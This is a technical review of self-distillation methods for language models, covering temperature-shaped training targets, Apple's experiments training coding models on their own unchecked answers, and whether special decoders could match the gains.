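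The new method beat sampling at a higher temperature by only 0.6 to 0.7 points, a small margin given that three of the benchmarks have 30 problems each. The gains also depend on the rewards that follow. The treatment alone left accuracy about the same, as expected from a temperature change that mostly preserves the ranking of tokens.

A further test used the rule that temperatures multiply. Training the treated model towards its own distribution at T = 0.8 lowered its entropy again and moved its parameters largely back along the path they had taken. The model still ended about half as far from its starting point as it had been after the treatment.

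### Contrasting early and late loops

Temperature can't raise C while lowering D, because it adjusts tokens only according to their probability. A second source of information inside the model can make this possible. *The Teacher Is Already Inside* (Linghua Zhang, 2026) uses looped language models, which run the same stack of layers several times for each token. Each loop can produce a next-token distribution, though normally only the last one matters.

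The target extends the change from the first loop to the last. If p₁ and p₄ are the original model's distributions after the first and fourth loops, the target is proportional to

p₄(v)^(1+w) / p₁(v)^w

With w = 0, the target is the output distribution of the model's last loop, and the loss and gradient are zero, as in naive self-training. Linghua Zhang uses w = 0.5. With that value, if the first loop gave every token the same probability, the target would be the last loop's distribution at a temperature of 0.67.

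The first loop usually does distinguish between tokens. Suppose it gives tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.06, and the last loop gives the usual 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The target is then 0.535, 0.269, 0.152 and 0.044. C gains probability because further computation made it more likely, and D loses probability for the opposite reason. This helps if later loops tend to correct the mistakes of earlier ones.

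Linghua Zhang trained Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a model with four loops, on its own responses to about 14,700 math problems. The training compared full probability distributions at each position and used no rewards or solutions. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 61.15% to 63.69%. In the same number of steps, reinforcement learning with correct answers reached 62.32%. A method that showed the teacher a worked solution reached 61.77%. Each method was run only once, so the differences between them are uncertain.

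As with temperature, the target has to stay frozen. If each round recomputes it from the newly trained last loop and the original first loop, the contrast between the two loops grows by a factor of 1.5 every time. In the example, the model would eventually put all its probability on C, even though the last loop originally gave C only 0.10, because C gained most between the two loops.

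## What simple self-distillation achieved in experiments

The derivations so far show how altered sampling changes a model, but not whether the model improves. Apple's April 2026 experiments are the main evidence that it does. All six models wrote correct programs more often after training on their own unchecked answers, with a largest gain of 12.9 percentage points.

### How Apple ran the experiment

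Zhang and colleagues tested models from three families, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters. They took their prompts from rSTARcoder, a collection of competitive-programming problems, and kept about 10,168 after removing duplicates. Each model answered each problem once. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own answers, without running the programs to check whether they worked.

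The settings differed from model to model. The table gives the temperatures.

| Model | Sampling the training data | Testing the trained model | Testing the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

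The researchers always sampled from the Qwen models with a top-k of 20, and with a top-p of 0.8 for the instruct models and 0.95 for the thinking models. They used the same truncation for Llama as for Qwen's instruct models, except that they set no top-k limit when testing the original Llama model.

These settings produce quite different targets. Llama's training temperature of 0.8 sharpens its distribution, while the other five models trained on flattened distributions. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had no truncation in its training data, so its target does not exclude any tokens.

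In every comparison, the trained model and its original used different decoding settings. Zhang and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings for the originals, but they do not explain how they chose the settings for the trained models or which training checkpoints produced the final scores. Their search over temperatures and truncation used the same benchmark as the main result. If they picked the settings from that search, the main scores are somewhat too high.

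### Results on LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and sorts them by release date. The version 6 set used here has 131 problems from February to May 2025, and the version 5 set has 374 from August 2024 to February 2025. Each model made ten attempts per problem. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | v6 pass@1, original | v6 pass@1, trained | Change | Change in v6 pass@5 | Change in v5 pass@1 |
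|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | +3.5 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | +7.5 | +15.8 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | +3.3 | +3.9 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | +12.9 | +18.1 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | +2.1 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | +5.3 | +1.9 | +3.1 |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved most on the harder problems. Its pass@1 rose by 6.5 points on easy problems, 14.2 on medium ones and 15.3 on hard ones. Its pass@5 on hard problems rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. The trained model still scored well below the untrained thinking model of the same size, which reached 66.1%.

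The Qwen thinking models gained less than the instruct models. They started from higher scores, and their training was also milder, with 300 steps instead of 2,500 and temperatures of 1.1 and 1.2 instead of 1.6. Either difference could explain the smaller gains, and the experiments do not test them separately.

The four Qwen models gained more at pass@5 than at pass@1. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that training preserved, and even increased, the variety of the models' answers. The scores rule out a collapse into one repeated answer, since pass@5 would then equal pass@1. But pass@5 can rise more than pass@1 without any increase in variety. If the chance of solving a problem goes from 5% to 10%, pass@1 rises by 5 points, while pass@5 rises by 18, from 23% to 41%. Llama and GPT-OSS-20B gained less at pass@5 than at pass@1, and on version 5 GPT-OSS-20B's pass@5 fell by 1.3 points.

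Measurements of Qwen3-30B-Instruct's probabilities fit the theory better. After training, the model's top-ranked tokens held more of the total probability, as expected from the support gate. Raising the evaluation temperature also had a bigger effect. Several tokens survived truncation in the trained model, with more even probabilities, whereas usually only one survived in the original model even at higher temperatures. Zhang and colleagues do not report these measurements separately for locks and forks, so the results support the proposed mechanism only indirectly.

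Response length is a possible alternative explanation that the paper does not address. Flatter sampling can produce longer answers, and a model that learns to write more before writing its final program may solve more problems. Results from Long and colleagues, who used similar settings on a smaller Qwen model, give some reason to check this. Over five rounds, their SSD loop trained on 7.3 million tokens and their standard-sampling loop on 6.4 million, with the same prompts and the same number of answers.

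### How much of the gain could be chance

Each problem on version 6 is worth 0.76 points, so the 12.9-point gain is equivalent to solving 17 more problems, while the 2.1-point gain is equivalent to solving fewer than three more.

Zhang and colleagues give no error bars for these results, so the standard errors here are rough estimates. If the change in a model's success rate varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average change has a standard error of 2.6 points on version 6 and 1.6 points on version 5. On that assumption, the two Qwen instruct models clearly improved on both versions. The other four models' gains on version 6 are about two standard errors or less. On version 5, Llama and Qwen3-30B-Thinking gained only 0.8 points each, about half a standard error.

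Pass@1 rose for all six models on both versions, which is better evidence of a general effect than any one of the small gains. However, the estimate doesn't account for differences between training runs. The paper reports one result per model, so readers can't tell how much the scores would change if Apple repeated the training with new samples.

Some training prompts could also overlap with the test problems. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates within the prompt set but do not mention comparing it with LiveCodeBench. Overlap would matter less here than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the prompts came without solutions.

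### The GPT-OSS-20B result

GPT-OSS-20B appears to have the third-largest gain, but its comparison is the least fair. The original model was decoded without truncation, while the trained version was decoded with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. Cutting off unlikely tokens during the test could have raised the score without any training. The paper does not give a score for the original model with the same truncation.

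The reported gain also conflicts with the scores by difficulty. On version 6, the model's pass@1 rose by 3.3 points on easy problems, fell by 0.8 on medium ones and rose by 1.7 on hard ones. The overall change is a weighted average of these three numbers, so it cannot exceed 3.3 points, but the table lists 5.3.

Most of the other version 6 scores fit a split of 31 easy, 39 medium and 61 hard problems. With that split, the original GPT-OSS-20B would score 73.0% overall instead of 69.1%, and training would have added only 1.3 points. The original Qwen3-30B-Thinking would score 64.7% instead of 66.1%, and its gain would be 3.5 points instead of 2.1. The error could be in either the overall scores or the scores by difficulty.

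On version 5, the scores for GPT-OSS-20B are consistent with each other and show a gain of 3.1 points, though decoding differed in the same way. Zhang and colleagues name only the Qwen and Llama models in a summary on Apple's research site.

### The temperature sweep

Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores from their temperature sweep on Qwen3-30B-Instruct. Without truncation in the training data, the curve peaks where the product of the training and evaluation temperatures is about 1.2. A model trained at T = 2 would reach that product at an evaluation temperature of 0.6, and one trained at T = 1.5 at 0.8. The multiplication rule predicts this pattern if training comes reasonably close to the ideal fit.

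With truncation, the trained models beat the original's 42.4% over a wider range of products, and the scores no longer followed one curve. The best run combined a training temperature of 2.0 and a top-k of 10 with an evaluation temperature of 1.1. It reached 49.7%, more than any untruncated run in the sweep. Its product was 2.2, far above the product at which untruncated runs peaked. According to the theory, such a high temperature can work because training has already made the tokens outside the retained support less likely, so more of the added randomness goes to tokens that truncation kept.

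The best score in the sweep is 5.6 points below the headline result of 55.3%. Zhang and colleagues shortened these runs to limit the compute the sweep needed, so longer training may account for much of the difference. The instruct models in the main experiment also made about eight passes over the same data, which gave them more opportunity to memorise their own samples. A useful control would be a run as long as the main experiment's on samples drawn at temperature 1 without truncation, which the sweep tested only in shorter runs.

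### Training on gibberish

Nobody checked SSD's training answers, and many of them may have been correct. To test whether this explains why SSD works, Zhang and colleagues made the data deliberately bad by sampling from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at T = 2.0 with no truncation.

About 62% of the resulting answers contained no code that a program could extract. In one example, sensible Python turned into a mixture of languages on line 13. The training loss ended at 11.29 nats, close to the 11.9 nats of a model that gives every token in Qwen's vocabulary the same probability. Most of the tokens in the training data were therefore close to random.

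The trained model still improved from 42.4% to 48.1% pass@1 and from 53.5% to 64.0% pass@5. On hard problems, pass@5 rose by 13.8 points. The training programs therefore don't need to be mostly correct for the model to improve, although this model scored 7.2 points below the one trained with truncation.

The 48.1% figure is the best of 100 scores, from ten checkpoints each tested at ten evaluation temperatures. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates the gain. If each score had a standard error of 1 point and all 100 configurations were equally good, the best score would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

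Selecting the best of 100 configurations does not seem to explain the whole gain, because 62 of them beat the original model's score and several with settings similar to the best one's came within 1 to 2 points of it. However, the improvement depended on the decoding settings. The tests used a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95, and scores fell below the original's once the evaluation temperature reached 1.3.

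The best configuration used an evaluation temperature of 0.9, so the product of the temperatures was 1.8. The sweep's curve peaked at a product of 1.2, so the product is only a rough guide to the best settings.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the useful signal came from reshaped token probabilities and that correct programs may not be the main cause of the gains. The experiment supports this, but about 37% of the answers still contained reasoning followed by a block of code, and some of the others began sensibly. The researchers did not train on the sensible and garbled parts separately, so it is unclear which parts produced the improvement.

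### Results outside competitive programming

Training on programming prompts could damage other abilities, because the model uses the same parameters in every context. Zhang and colleagues tested five of the six models, all except GPT-OSS-20B, on other tasks. The table shows some of the scores before and after training. AIME is a mathematics competition, HumanEval Shell tests short command-line programs, CruxEval Output asks a model to predict what code returns, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

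| Model | AIME 2024 | HumanEval Shell | CruxEval Output | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.7 → 0.3 | 25.3 → 29.1 | 5.9 → 10.1 | 68.4 → 68.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.3 → 55.0 | 47.5 → 31.7 | 77.6 → 77.6 | 70.6 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.0 → 84.3 | 41.1 → 38.6 | 39.5 → 49.6 | 68.7 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 77.3 → 78.9 | 51.3 → 50.6 | 82.9 → 81.1 | 80.2 → 80.1 |
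| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91.3 → 90.6 | 52.5 → 50.6 | 92.4 → 91.6 | 78.7 → 78.4 |

The two 30-billion-parameter models changed by less than 2 points on every test. They kept their other abilities, but the improvement in competitive programming did not clearly carry over to mathematics or general programming.

Smaller models changed more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 6.3 points on AIME 2024 and 15.8 on HumanEval Shell, but its score on the Python version of HumanEval rose from 87.8% to 88.4%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained about 10 points on CruxEval Output and 9 on the related task of finding an input that produces a given output.

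Zhang and colleagues read Llama's answers on AIME and found that it often wrote a block of code instead of a number, which seems to explain its lower score. The training prompts for instruct models requested a Python solution inside a code block, so Llama had apparently learned to answer that way even when nobody asked for code. A similar bias towards Python might explain Qwen3-4B-Instruct's loss on shell programs, but Zhang and colleagues did not investigate this.

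These losses are consistent with the theory. The support gate and the entropy term describe the effect of training in the contexts it covers, and neither preserves the model's behaviour in other contexts. The 30-billion-parameter models may have been better at keeping training on one kind of task from affecting others.

### Mathematics, science and code at a lower temperature

No independent group appears to have repeated Apple's main result with the same models, prompts and settings. The closest outside evidence comes from experiments with different aims.

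*Self-Verified Distillation*, a Stanford study from May 2026, includes a version that trains Qwen3-4B on its own solutions without checking whether they are correct. The sampling temperature was 0.8 and top-p was 0.95, so the training target was sharper than the model's original distribution. The study used separate prompts for mathematics, science and programming, and trained a model for each. The table gives the results on problems that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

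| Field | Benchmark | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2026 | 59.3% | 62.3% | +3.0 |
| Mathematics | HMMT, February 2025 | 39.3% | 41.0% | +1.7 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 50.8% | 56.1% | +5.3 |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5% | 9.7% | +1.2 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1% | 43.0% | −2.1 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5% | 36.4% | −1.1 |

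Scores rose modestly in mathematics and science and fell slightly in programming, the reverse of what Apple's results might lead one to expect. Each change is weak evidence on its own. AIME, for instance, has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 3.0 points is less than one problem, even averaged over ten attempts. But scores also rose by 2.1 to 8.3 points on all six mathematics and science benchmarks used for choosing checkpoints, and fell by 1.9 points on the programming one.

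The gains in mathematics and science may come partly from filtering the responses, not only from the altered probabilities. The researchers limited each response to 32,768 tokens and discarded those with incomplete reasoning or no final answer. This filter shifts the target distribution towards solutions that finish within the limit, so the model may have learned to reach an answer more reliably. The shift is large if the original model often fails to finish.

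The losses in programming do not refute SSD, because Apple trained its Qwen models at temperatures above 1. If the Stanford tests also used a temperature of 0.8, the product of the training and test temperatures was 0.64, about half the best value in Apple's untruncated sweep.

How often the data is repeated could also matter. The study had about 9,200 programming questions and 53,000 mathematics questions. With one response per question, a full run of 4,000 steps would pass over the programming data about 28 times and the mathematics data about five times. The study's verified data gave better scores on all six benchmarks in the table.

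*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains models in mathematics on a related target. The target raises the probability of a whole response to a power α and rescales, whereas ordinary temperature adjusts one token at a time. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.3% at temperature 1 and 70.1% at the lower temperature 1/α on 200 problems sampled from MATH500, a set of competition-style questions. A self-training method tested on this model could therefore appear to add about 20 points if its baseline used temperature 1.

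### Apple's kind of target over several rounds

The five-round loop that Long and colleagues ran came closer to Apple's settings, but it lowered pass@1. It preserved more variety than standard sampling did, even among equal numbers of correct programs. In random sets of four correct programs for the same problem, the SSD model averaged 3.27 different structures and the standard-sampling model averaged 2.75.

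The drop in accuracy does not show that Apple's single round fails. Each round of the loop sampled from the newly trained model, so the effect of temperature could compound. Five rounds at T = 1.5, each fitted exactly, would have the same effect on the retained tokens as one round at T = 7.6. The actual training was far too light for that, since each round made a single pass and changed only a small set of added parameters. The final tests also used a top-p of 0.95 and no top-k, which allows a larger number of unlikely tokens than Apple's settings did.

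In a separate one-round experiment on 64 problems, SSD and the paper's own method had nearly the same pass@1, 36.9% and 36.7%. The paper's method, which weakens some of the model's internal signals while it generates training data, solved two more problems than SSD when each had 64 attempts per problem.

### Newer models, calibration and refusals

All six models Apple tested date from 2024 or 2025. Light and colleagues ran a baseline on the newer Qwen3.5-4B, but it was close to naive self-training, so it provides little evidence about altered targets. It is unknown whether SSD helps the much stronger models of late 2026.

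Neither Apple's experiments nor the later ones report how SSD affects calibration, but there is reason to expect a change. Students trained on truncated targets became overconfident in the distillation experiments by Anshumann and colleagues, and SSD also trains on truncated targets for five of Apple's six models. High training temperatures could partly offset this overconfidence at forks. At locks, the model should become more certain whether or not its preferred token is right.

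The same experiments did not measure refusals, including whether a model still declines harmful requests after training. Programming prompts rarely call for a refusal, so the training data would do little to preserve that behaviour directly. Training on such prompts can also change a model's responses to very different requests, as Llama's habit of answering mathematics questions with code shows.

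## Whether decoding the original model could give the same gain

Apple's recipe changes a model's weights, but the distribution the model is trained towards comes entirely from sampling settings. If someone could get the same programs by sampling differently from the original model, fine-tuning would add only convenience. Zhang and colleagues argue that no decoding settings can do this, and support this with a sweep of temperatures, a proof and a small artificial model. The proof is correct, but it covers a narrower class of decoders than their conclusion requires.

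### Locks, forks and a single temperature

The argument starts from the difference between locks and forks. The position after the characters "if n ==" is a lock, because a program usually needs one particular value there. The start of a function's body is a fork, because the next token might begin a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure, any of which could lead to a working program.

A low temperature makes mistakes at locks rarer, but it also makes the model take the same branch at nearly every fork. Raising the temperature lets the model take other branches more often, but also makes mistakes at locks more common. An ordinary decoder uses one temperature for the whole response, so its best setting is a compromise. Zhang and colleagues think SSD reduces this trade-off by removing the tails at locks, so that a higher temperature causes fewer mistakes there.

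Using one temperature for every question is a similar compromise, but it seems to lower the success rate only a little. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on LiveCodeBench and two other benchmarks, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question the success rate had a single peak, but the peaks were at different temperatures. Spreading several attempts over the best mix of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. The advantage was much smaller when they retuned the single temperature for each number of attempts.

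With only one attempt, a mix of temperatures cannot beat the best single temperature, because its expected score is an average of the scores at the individual temperatures. However, locks and forks alternate within a response, and Orly and colleagues did not vary the temperature within a response.

### The temperature sweep on the original models

The temperature sweep covered other original models besides Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The table shows SSD's pass@1 gains on LiveCodeBench v6, in percentage points, over the original models at their recommended settings and at their best temperatures in the sweep.

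| Model | Gain over recommended settings | Gain over best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Tuning the original model's temperature recovers less than a tenth of the gain from training for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, but about half of it for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The remaining 1.1 points for Qwen3-30B-Thinking amount to one or two problems out of 131. On hard problems, the trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct beat the original model at its best setting by 13.3 points at pass@1 and 19.4 at pass@5.

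The token statistics help explain why the original model's scores vary so little. Truncation usually leaves it with only one token, so changing the temperature has almost no effect. The trained model keeps several tokens, and their entropy was higher than the original's even where the two models gave similar total probability to their top 20 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues take these measurements as a sign that training changed the model in a way decoding cannot copy. But the training data was sampled at T = 1.6, which flattens the distribution over the retained tokens, and a decoder that did the same would show the same pattern. The measurements also suggest that truncation is the more important setting to vary, but the reported sweep varies only temperature.

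### What a single pass can do

The proof concerns decoders that apply temperature, top-k and top-p once each, in any fixed order. It has four steps:

1. Temperature raises every probability to the same power, 1/T, which preserves the ranking of the tokens.
2. Top-k and top-p each keep an unbroken run of tokens from the top of that ranking.
3. Rescaling multiplies all the surviving probabilities by the same factor, so it leaves their ratios alone.
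4. The result is therefore always the top m tokens of the original ranking, with their original probabilities raised to the power 1/T and rescaled. The order of the operations can change only m.

A decoder of this kind therefore cannot keep the third-ranked token without also keeping the first and second, even if the second is wrong. It also scales every gap between log-probabilities by the same factor, so it cannot flatten the distribution over some of the surviving tokens while sharpening it over others. With vLLM's order, a higher temperature also tends to increase m, so the setting that adds variety at forks also keeps more wrong tokens at locks.

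Training can escape both restrictions, since it can reorder tokens and change the gaps differently in different contexts. But a model that fits its target exactly still has both restrictions, because the target keeps only the original model's top tokens and raises their probabilities to a single power. The restrictions therefore cannot explain why such a model would do better than a decoder.

### The toy model

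Zhang and colleagues illustrate their argument with an artificial model that has a vocabulary of 16 tokens. To succeed, it must choose correctly at a starting point, at one fork and at three locks in a row.

| Position | Right tokens | Most likely wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 and 0.190 | 0.329 |
| Fork | 0.148 | 0.280 |
| Each lock | 0.750 | 0.055 |

The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of a right choice at the start, at the fork and at each lock:

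P(success) = P(start) × P(fork) × P(lock)³

They apply SSD with a training temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.85. At a lock, this leaves two tokens, with probabilities of 0.948 and 0.052. They then decode both models with a top-p of 0.80 and look for the best single temperature.

| Model | Best temperature | P(start) | P(fork) | P(lock) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.639 | 0.469 | 0.178 | 1 | 8.32% |
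| Trained | 2.091 | 0.602 | 0.229 | 1 | 13.77% |

Neither model makes mistakes at locks in these runs, because only the right token survives truncation there. The trained model does better because it can sample at a much higher temperature without making mistakes at locks, and the higher temperature makes the right tokens at the start and the fork more likely. At one high temperature, the trained model succeeds 13.8% of the time and the original only 0.3%.

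Training and evaluation temperatures multiply, so the trained model in the toy example works at an overall temperature of 0.9 × 2.091, or 1.88. If we sample from the original model at that temperature, using vLLM's order, keeping four tokens at the fork as the trained model does requires a top-p threshold above 0.45. But keeping only one token at the locks requires a threshold of about 0.40 or less, so no threshold does both.

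Truncating before applying the temperature removes the conflict. A top-p threshold of 0.7 then keeps one token at each lock, four at the fork and three at the start, the same tokens the trained model keeps. Applying a temperature of 1.88 to these tokens gives the same probabilities as the trained model and the same 13.77%. This is still a single pass, and llama.cpp truncates before applying temperature by default.

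Working through the toy's probabilities gives the following results for the original model, with no training.

| Decoder applied to the original model | Success |
|---|---|
| T = 0.9 and top-p 0.85, then T = 2.091 and top-p 0.80 | 13.77% |
| Top-p 0.7, then T = 1.88 | 13.77% |
| T = 1, then top-p 0.4 | 13.1% |
| T = 1.5, then top-p 0.3 | 16.5% |
| Top-p 0.4, then T = 10 | 23.6% |

Even with vLLM's order, the original model can beat the trained model's 13.77% if the threshold is low enough. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.65 to 0.90, and the trained model led by 1.4 to 5.4 points across that range. Lower thresholds would help the trained model too. Both models approach 25% if the decoder keeps the top two tokens at the start and the fork and makes them equally likely. So the trained model's advantage in the toy depends on which settings the comparison allows. Low thresholds suit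 the toy because a right token always ranks first or second, but in real code they would often remove a good option.

Zhang and colleagues address the suggestion of truncating before applying temperature. They argue that the cut still depends on the original model's probabilities, so it may keep wrong tokens at a lock or drop a useful branch at a fork, and temperature cannot repair either mistake. Their training data can contain the same mistakes, because the original model's probabilities also determine which tokens survive truncation there.

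### A two-stage decoder

The first row of the last table is a two-stage decoder. It takes the original model's logits, applies the training-time temperature and truncation, rescales, and then applies the evaluation-time temperature and truncation. If the trained model fits its target exactly, the first stage outputs the trained model's distribution, so the two-stage decoder has the same next-token probabilities in every context as the trained model decoded with the evaluation-time settings. Since both generate one token at a time, they also produce every complete program with the same probability.

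This decoder uses the same fixed settings in every context, but it truncates twice, so the proof does not cover it. The next table shows the decoder applied to the four-token example with Apple's settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct: T = 1.6 for training, T = 0.9 for evaluation, and a top-p of 0.8 for both. The top-k of 20 has no effect because the example has only four tokens.

| Decoder | A | B | C | D |
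|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings (T = 0.7, top-p 0.8) | 0.777 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| One pass at the combined temperature (T = 1.44, top-p 0.8) | 0.546 | 0.297 | 0.157 | 0 |
| Two stages | 0.647 | 0.353 | 0 | 0 |

The two-stage decoder brings the probabilities of A and B closer together than the recommended settings do, while still excluding C. In this one context, a single pass at T = 1.44 with a top-p of 0.75 would do the same. The two kinds of decoder differ when the same settings have to work in many contexts, as they do at the fork and locks in the toy example.

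Nobody appears to have published a test of a two-stage decoder on a real model. The test would need no training, only a small change to the sampling code, and researchers could compare the decoder's score on LiveCodeBench v6 directly with the trained model's 55.3%. If the scores matched, fine-tuning would only have stored a decoding rule in the weights. That would still be useful, since people could then run the model with ordinary software.

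If the trained model did better than decoding from the original model, the extra gain would have to come from something other than the target. Training might fit the target imperfectly in a way that happens to help, or what the model learns in some contexts might improve its predictions in others. Splitting the loss into a support gate, an entropy term and a KL term explains neither effect, because the split treats each context separately and the loss is lowest when the model fits the target perfectly.

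### The stress test as the sharpest case

Zhang and colleagues grant that decoding the original model can match training when the training data is sampled without truncation and the fit is ideal, because the trained model is then the original at another temperature. Their stress test meets the first condition, since they trained on near-gibberish sampled at T = 2 without truncation.

That model reached 48.1% at an evaluation temperature of 0.9, with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. Under the ideal fit, the original model would get the same score in a single pass at T = 1.8 with the same truncation. The published sweep does not include this comparison because it used Qwen's recommended top-p of 0.8.

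The original model would probably score below 48.1% at those settings. In the lock from earlier, the right token has probability 0.97, with a thousand wrong tokens sharing the remaining 0.03. At the recommended settings, the decoder can choose only the right token. At T = 1.8, with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95, it would choose a wrong token 0.9% of the time, so a program with 100 such locks would have a 61% chance of at least one mistake.

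If the original model does score lower, the trained model is not an ideal fit. An ideal fit is doubtful anyway, because sampling at T = 2 soon turns a program into nonsense, so most contexts in the training data look nothing like the later lines of a working program. Anything the model learned about those lines had to carry over from other contexts.

A decoder may be able to reproduce even an imperfect fit. A model that had moved only part of the way towards T = 2 in every context would behave roughly like the original at some lower temperature, and a decoder could copy that too. Zhang and colleagues' sweep gives this some support, since the product of the two temperatures accounted for most of the variation in scores among models trained without truncation. The only changes a decoder could not copy are those that differ between contexts in ways the original's probabilities do not determine.

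### What training could add

Shared parameters could produce such changes. Suppose a model treats four similar contexts almost alike, and the right token ranks first in three of them and second in the fourth. If truncation keeps only the top token, the training data contains the right token in three contexts and a wrong one in the fourth. A model that fits all four together gives the right token a probability of about 0.75 everywhere, so that token now ranks first in the fourth context too. No single-pass or two-stage decoder could do this, because temperature and truncation never change the ranking.

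The same averaging does harm where the original model is wrong in most of the similar contexts. It helps only if the model's mistakes are exceptions to patterns it mostly gets right. Translation experiments with dropout by He and colleagues suggest that averaging does correct mistakes of this kind.

After training, Llama tended to answer mathematics questions with code. A two-stage decoder would not be expected to turn a numerical answer into a Python program, so training did more than store a decoding rule. Its effects carried over to new contexts, but it is unclear how much of the gain on LiveCodeBench arose this way. Some of the gain might come from better formatting or answer length, which any fine-tuning on programming answers could encourage.

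### Tempering whole sequences

Decoders can also use information unavailable to token-by-token rules. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) studied power sampling, which draws a whole response y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where α is above 1. *Sharpen Without Search* trained toward the same kind of target. Sampling each token at temperature 1/α is not equivalent, because it ignores what is likely to follow that token.

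They show the difference with texts of two tokens. Three texts are possible, ab, ba and bb, with relative weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. With α = 2, the two methods treat the first token as follows:

- Ordinary temperature adds up the weights of all the texts that begin with a token and then squares the total. This gives 0.40² = 0.160 for a and (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.250 for b, so a has a probability of 0.39.
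- Power sampling squares the weight of each text and then adds. This gives 0.160 for a and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for b, so a has a probability of 0.56.

Power sampling prefers token a because it leads to the single most likely text. Token b is more likely on its own, but it leads to two texts that are each less likely.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive the exact size of the gap. Let H_α(a) be the Rényi entropy of everything that could follow token a. Power sampling multiplies the odds of a against b, relative to ordinary temperature, by

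exp[(1 − α)(H_α(a) − H_α(b))]

In the example, the entropy is zero after a and log 2 after b, so the factor is 2. This matches the odds of a against b, which are 0.64 with ordinary temperature and 1.28 with power sampling.

A decoder cannot compute these entropies directly, because they involve every possible continuation. Karan and Du approximate power sampling with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose total is unknown. It builds up the response in blocks, and after adding each block it repeatedly picks a random position, rewrites everything from there on, and either accepts or rejects the new ending. If the new endings come from plain sampling, the probability of accepting one is

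min{1, [p(new) / p(old)]^(α − 1)}

With α = 4, the algorithm always accepts a more likely text and accepts one that is half as likely with probability 1/8.

### What decoding alone achieves

Karan and Du tested power sampling on three models, using mathematics, programming, science and general questions. It nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, which has the kind of problems used in that training, and did better on HumanEval's programming problems. Its answers also varied more between attempts than those of the models trained with reinforcement learning. The original models could therefore give much better single answers than they did with plain sampling.

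Tomihari and Sato separated the contributions of temperature, power sampling and training. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, with α = 4 and the corresponding temperature of 0.25. They produced the trained model by fine-tuning the original on its own power samples for 500 other problems.

| Model | Sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T = 1 | 50.8% |
| Original | T = 0.25 | 68.3% |
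| Original | Power sampling | 71.4% |
| Trained on power samples | T = 1 | 64.3% |
| Trained on power samples | T = 0.25 | 72.2% |

Lowering the temperature alone gives 17.5 of the 20.6 points that power sampling adds. The trained model scores 3.9 points higher than the original at the same low temperature, but its lead over power sampling is within the variation between random seeds. Choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, from samples with four different seeds, gave 75.6% for the original model at T = 0.25 and 76.8% for the trained model.

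Training has a clearer purpose here than in SSD. Tomihari and Sato prove that a rule using only the next-token probabilities cannot in general reproduce power sampling. Fine-tuning on power samples therefore moves the sampler's heavy computation from every use of the model to a single round of training. SSD's target is already a token-by-token rule, so a decoder can apply it directly with little extra computation.

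Other researchers have reduced the computation that sequence-level decoding needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial responses in parallel instead of rewriting one. It ran 7 to 40 times faster than the Metropolis–Hastings version and matched or beat its accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that power sampling differs from plain sampling mainly at a few high-entropy positions, which resemble Apple's forks, and they concentrate the rewriting there. In *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) report that their decoder, which changes no parameters, gets better average results than low temperature, beam search or power sampling.

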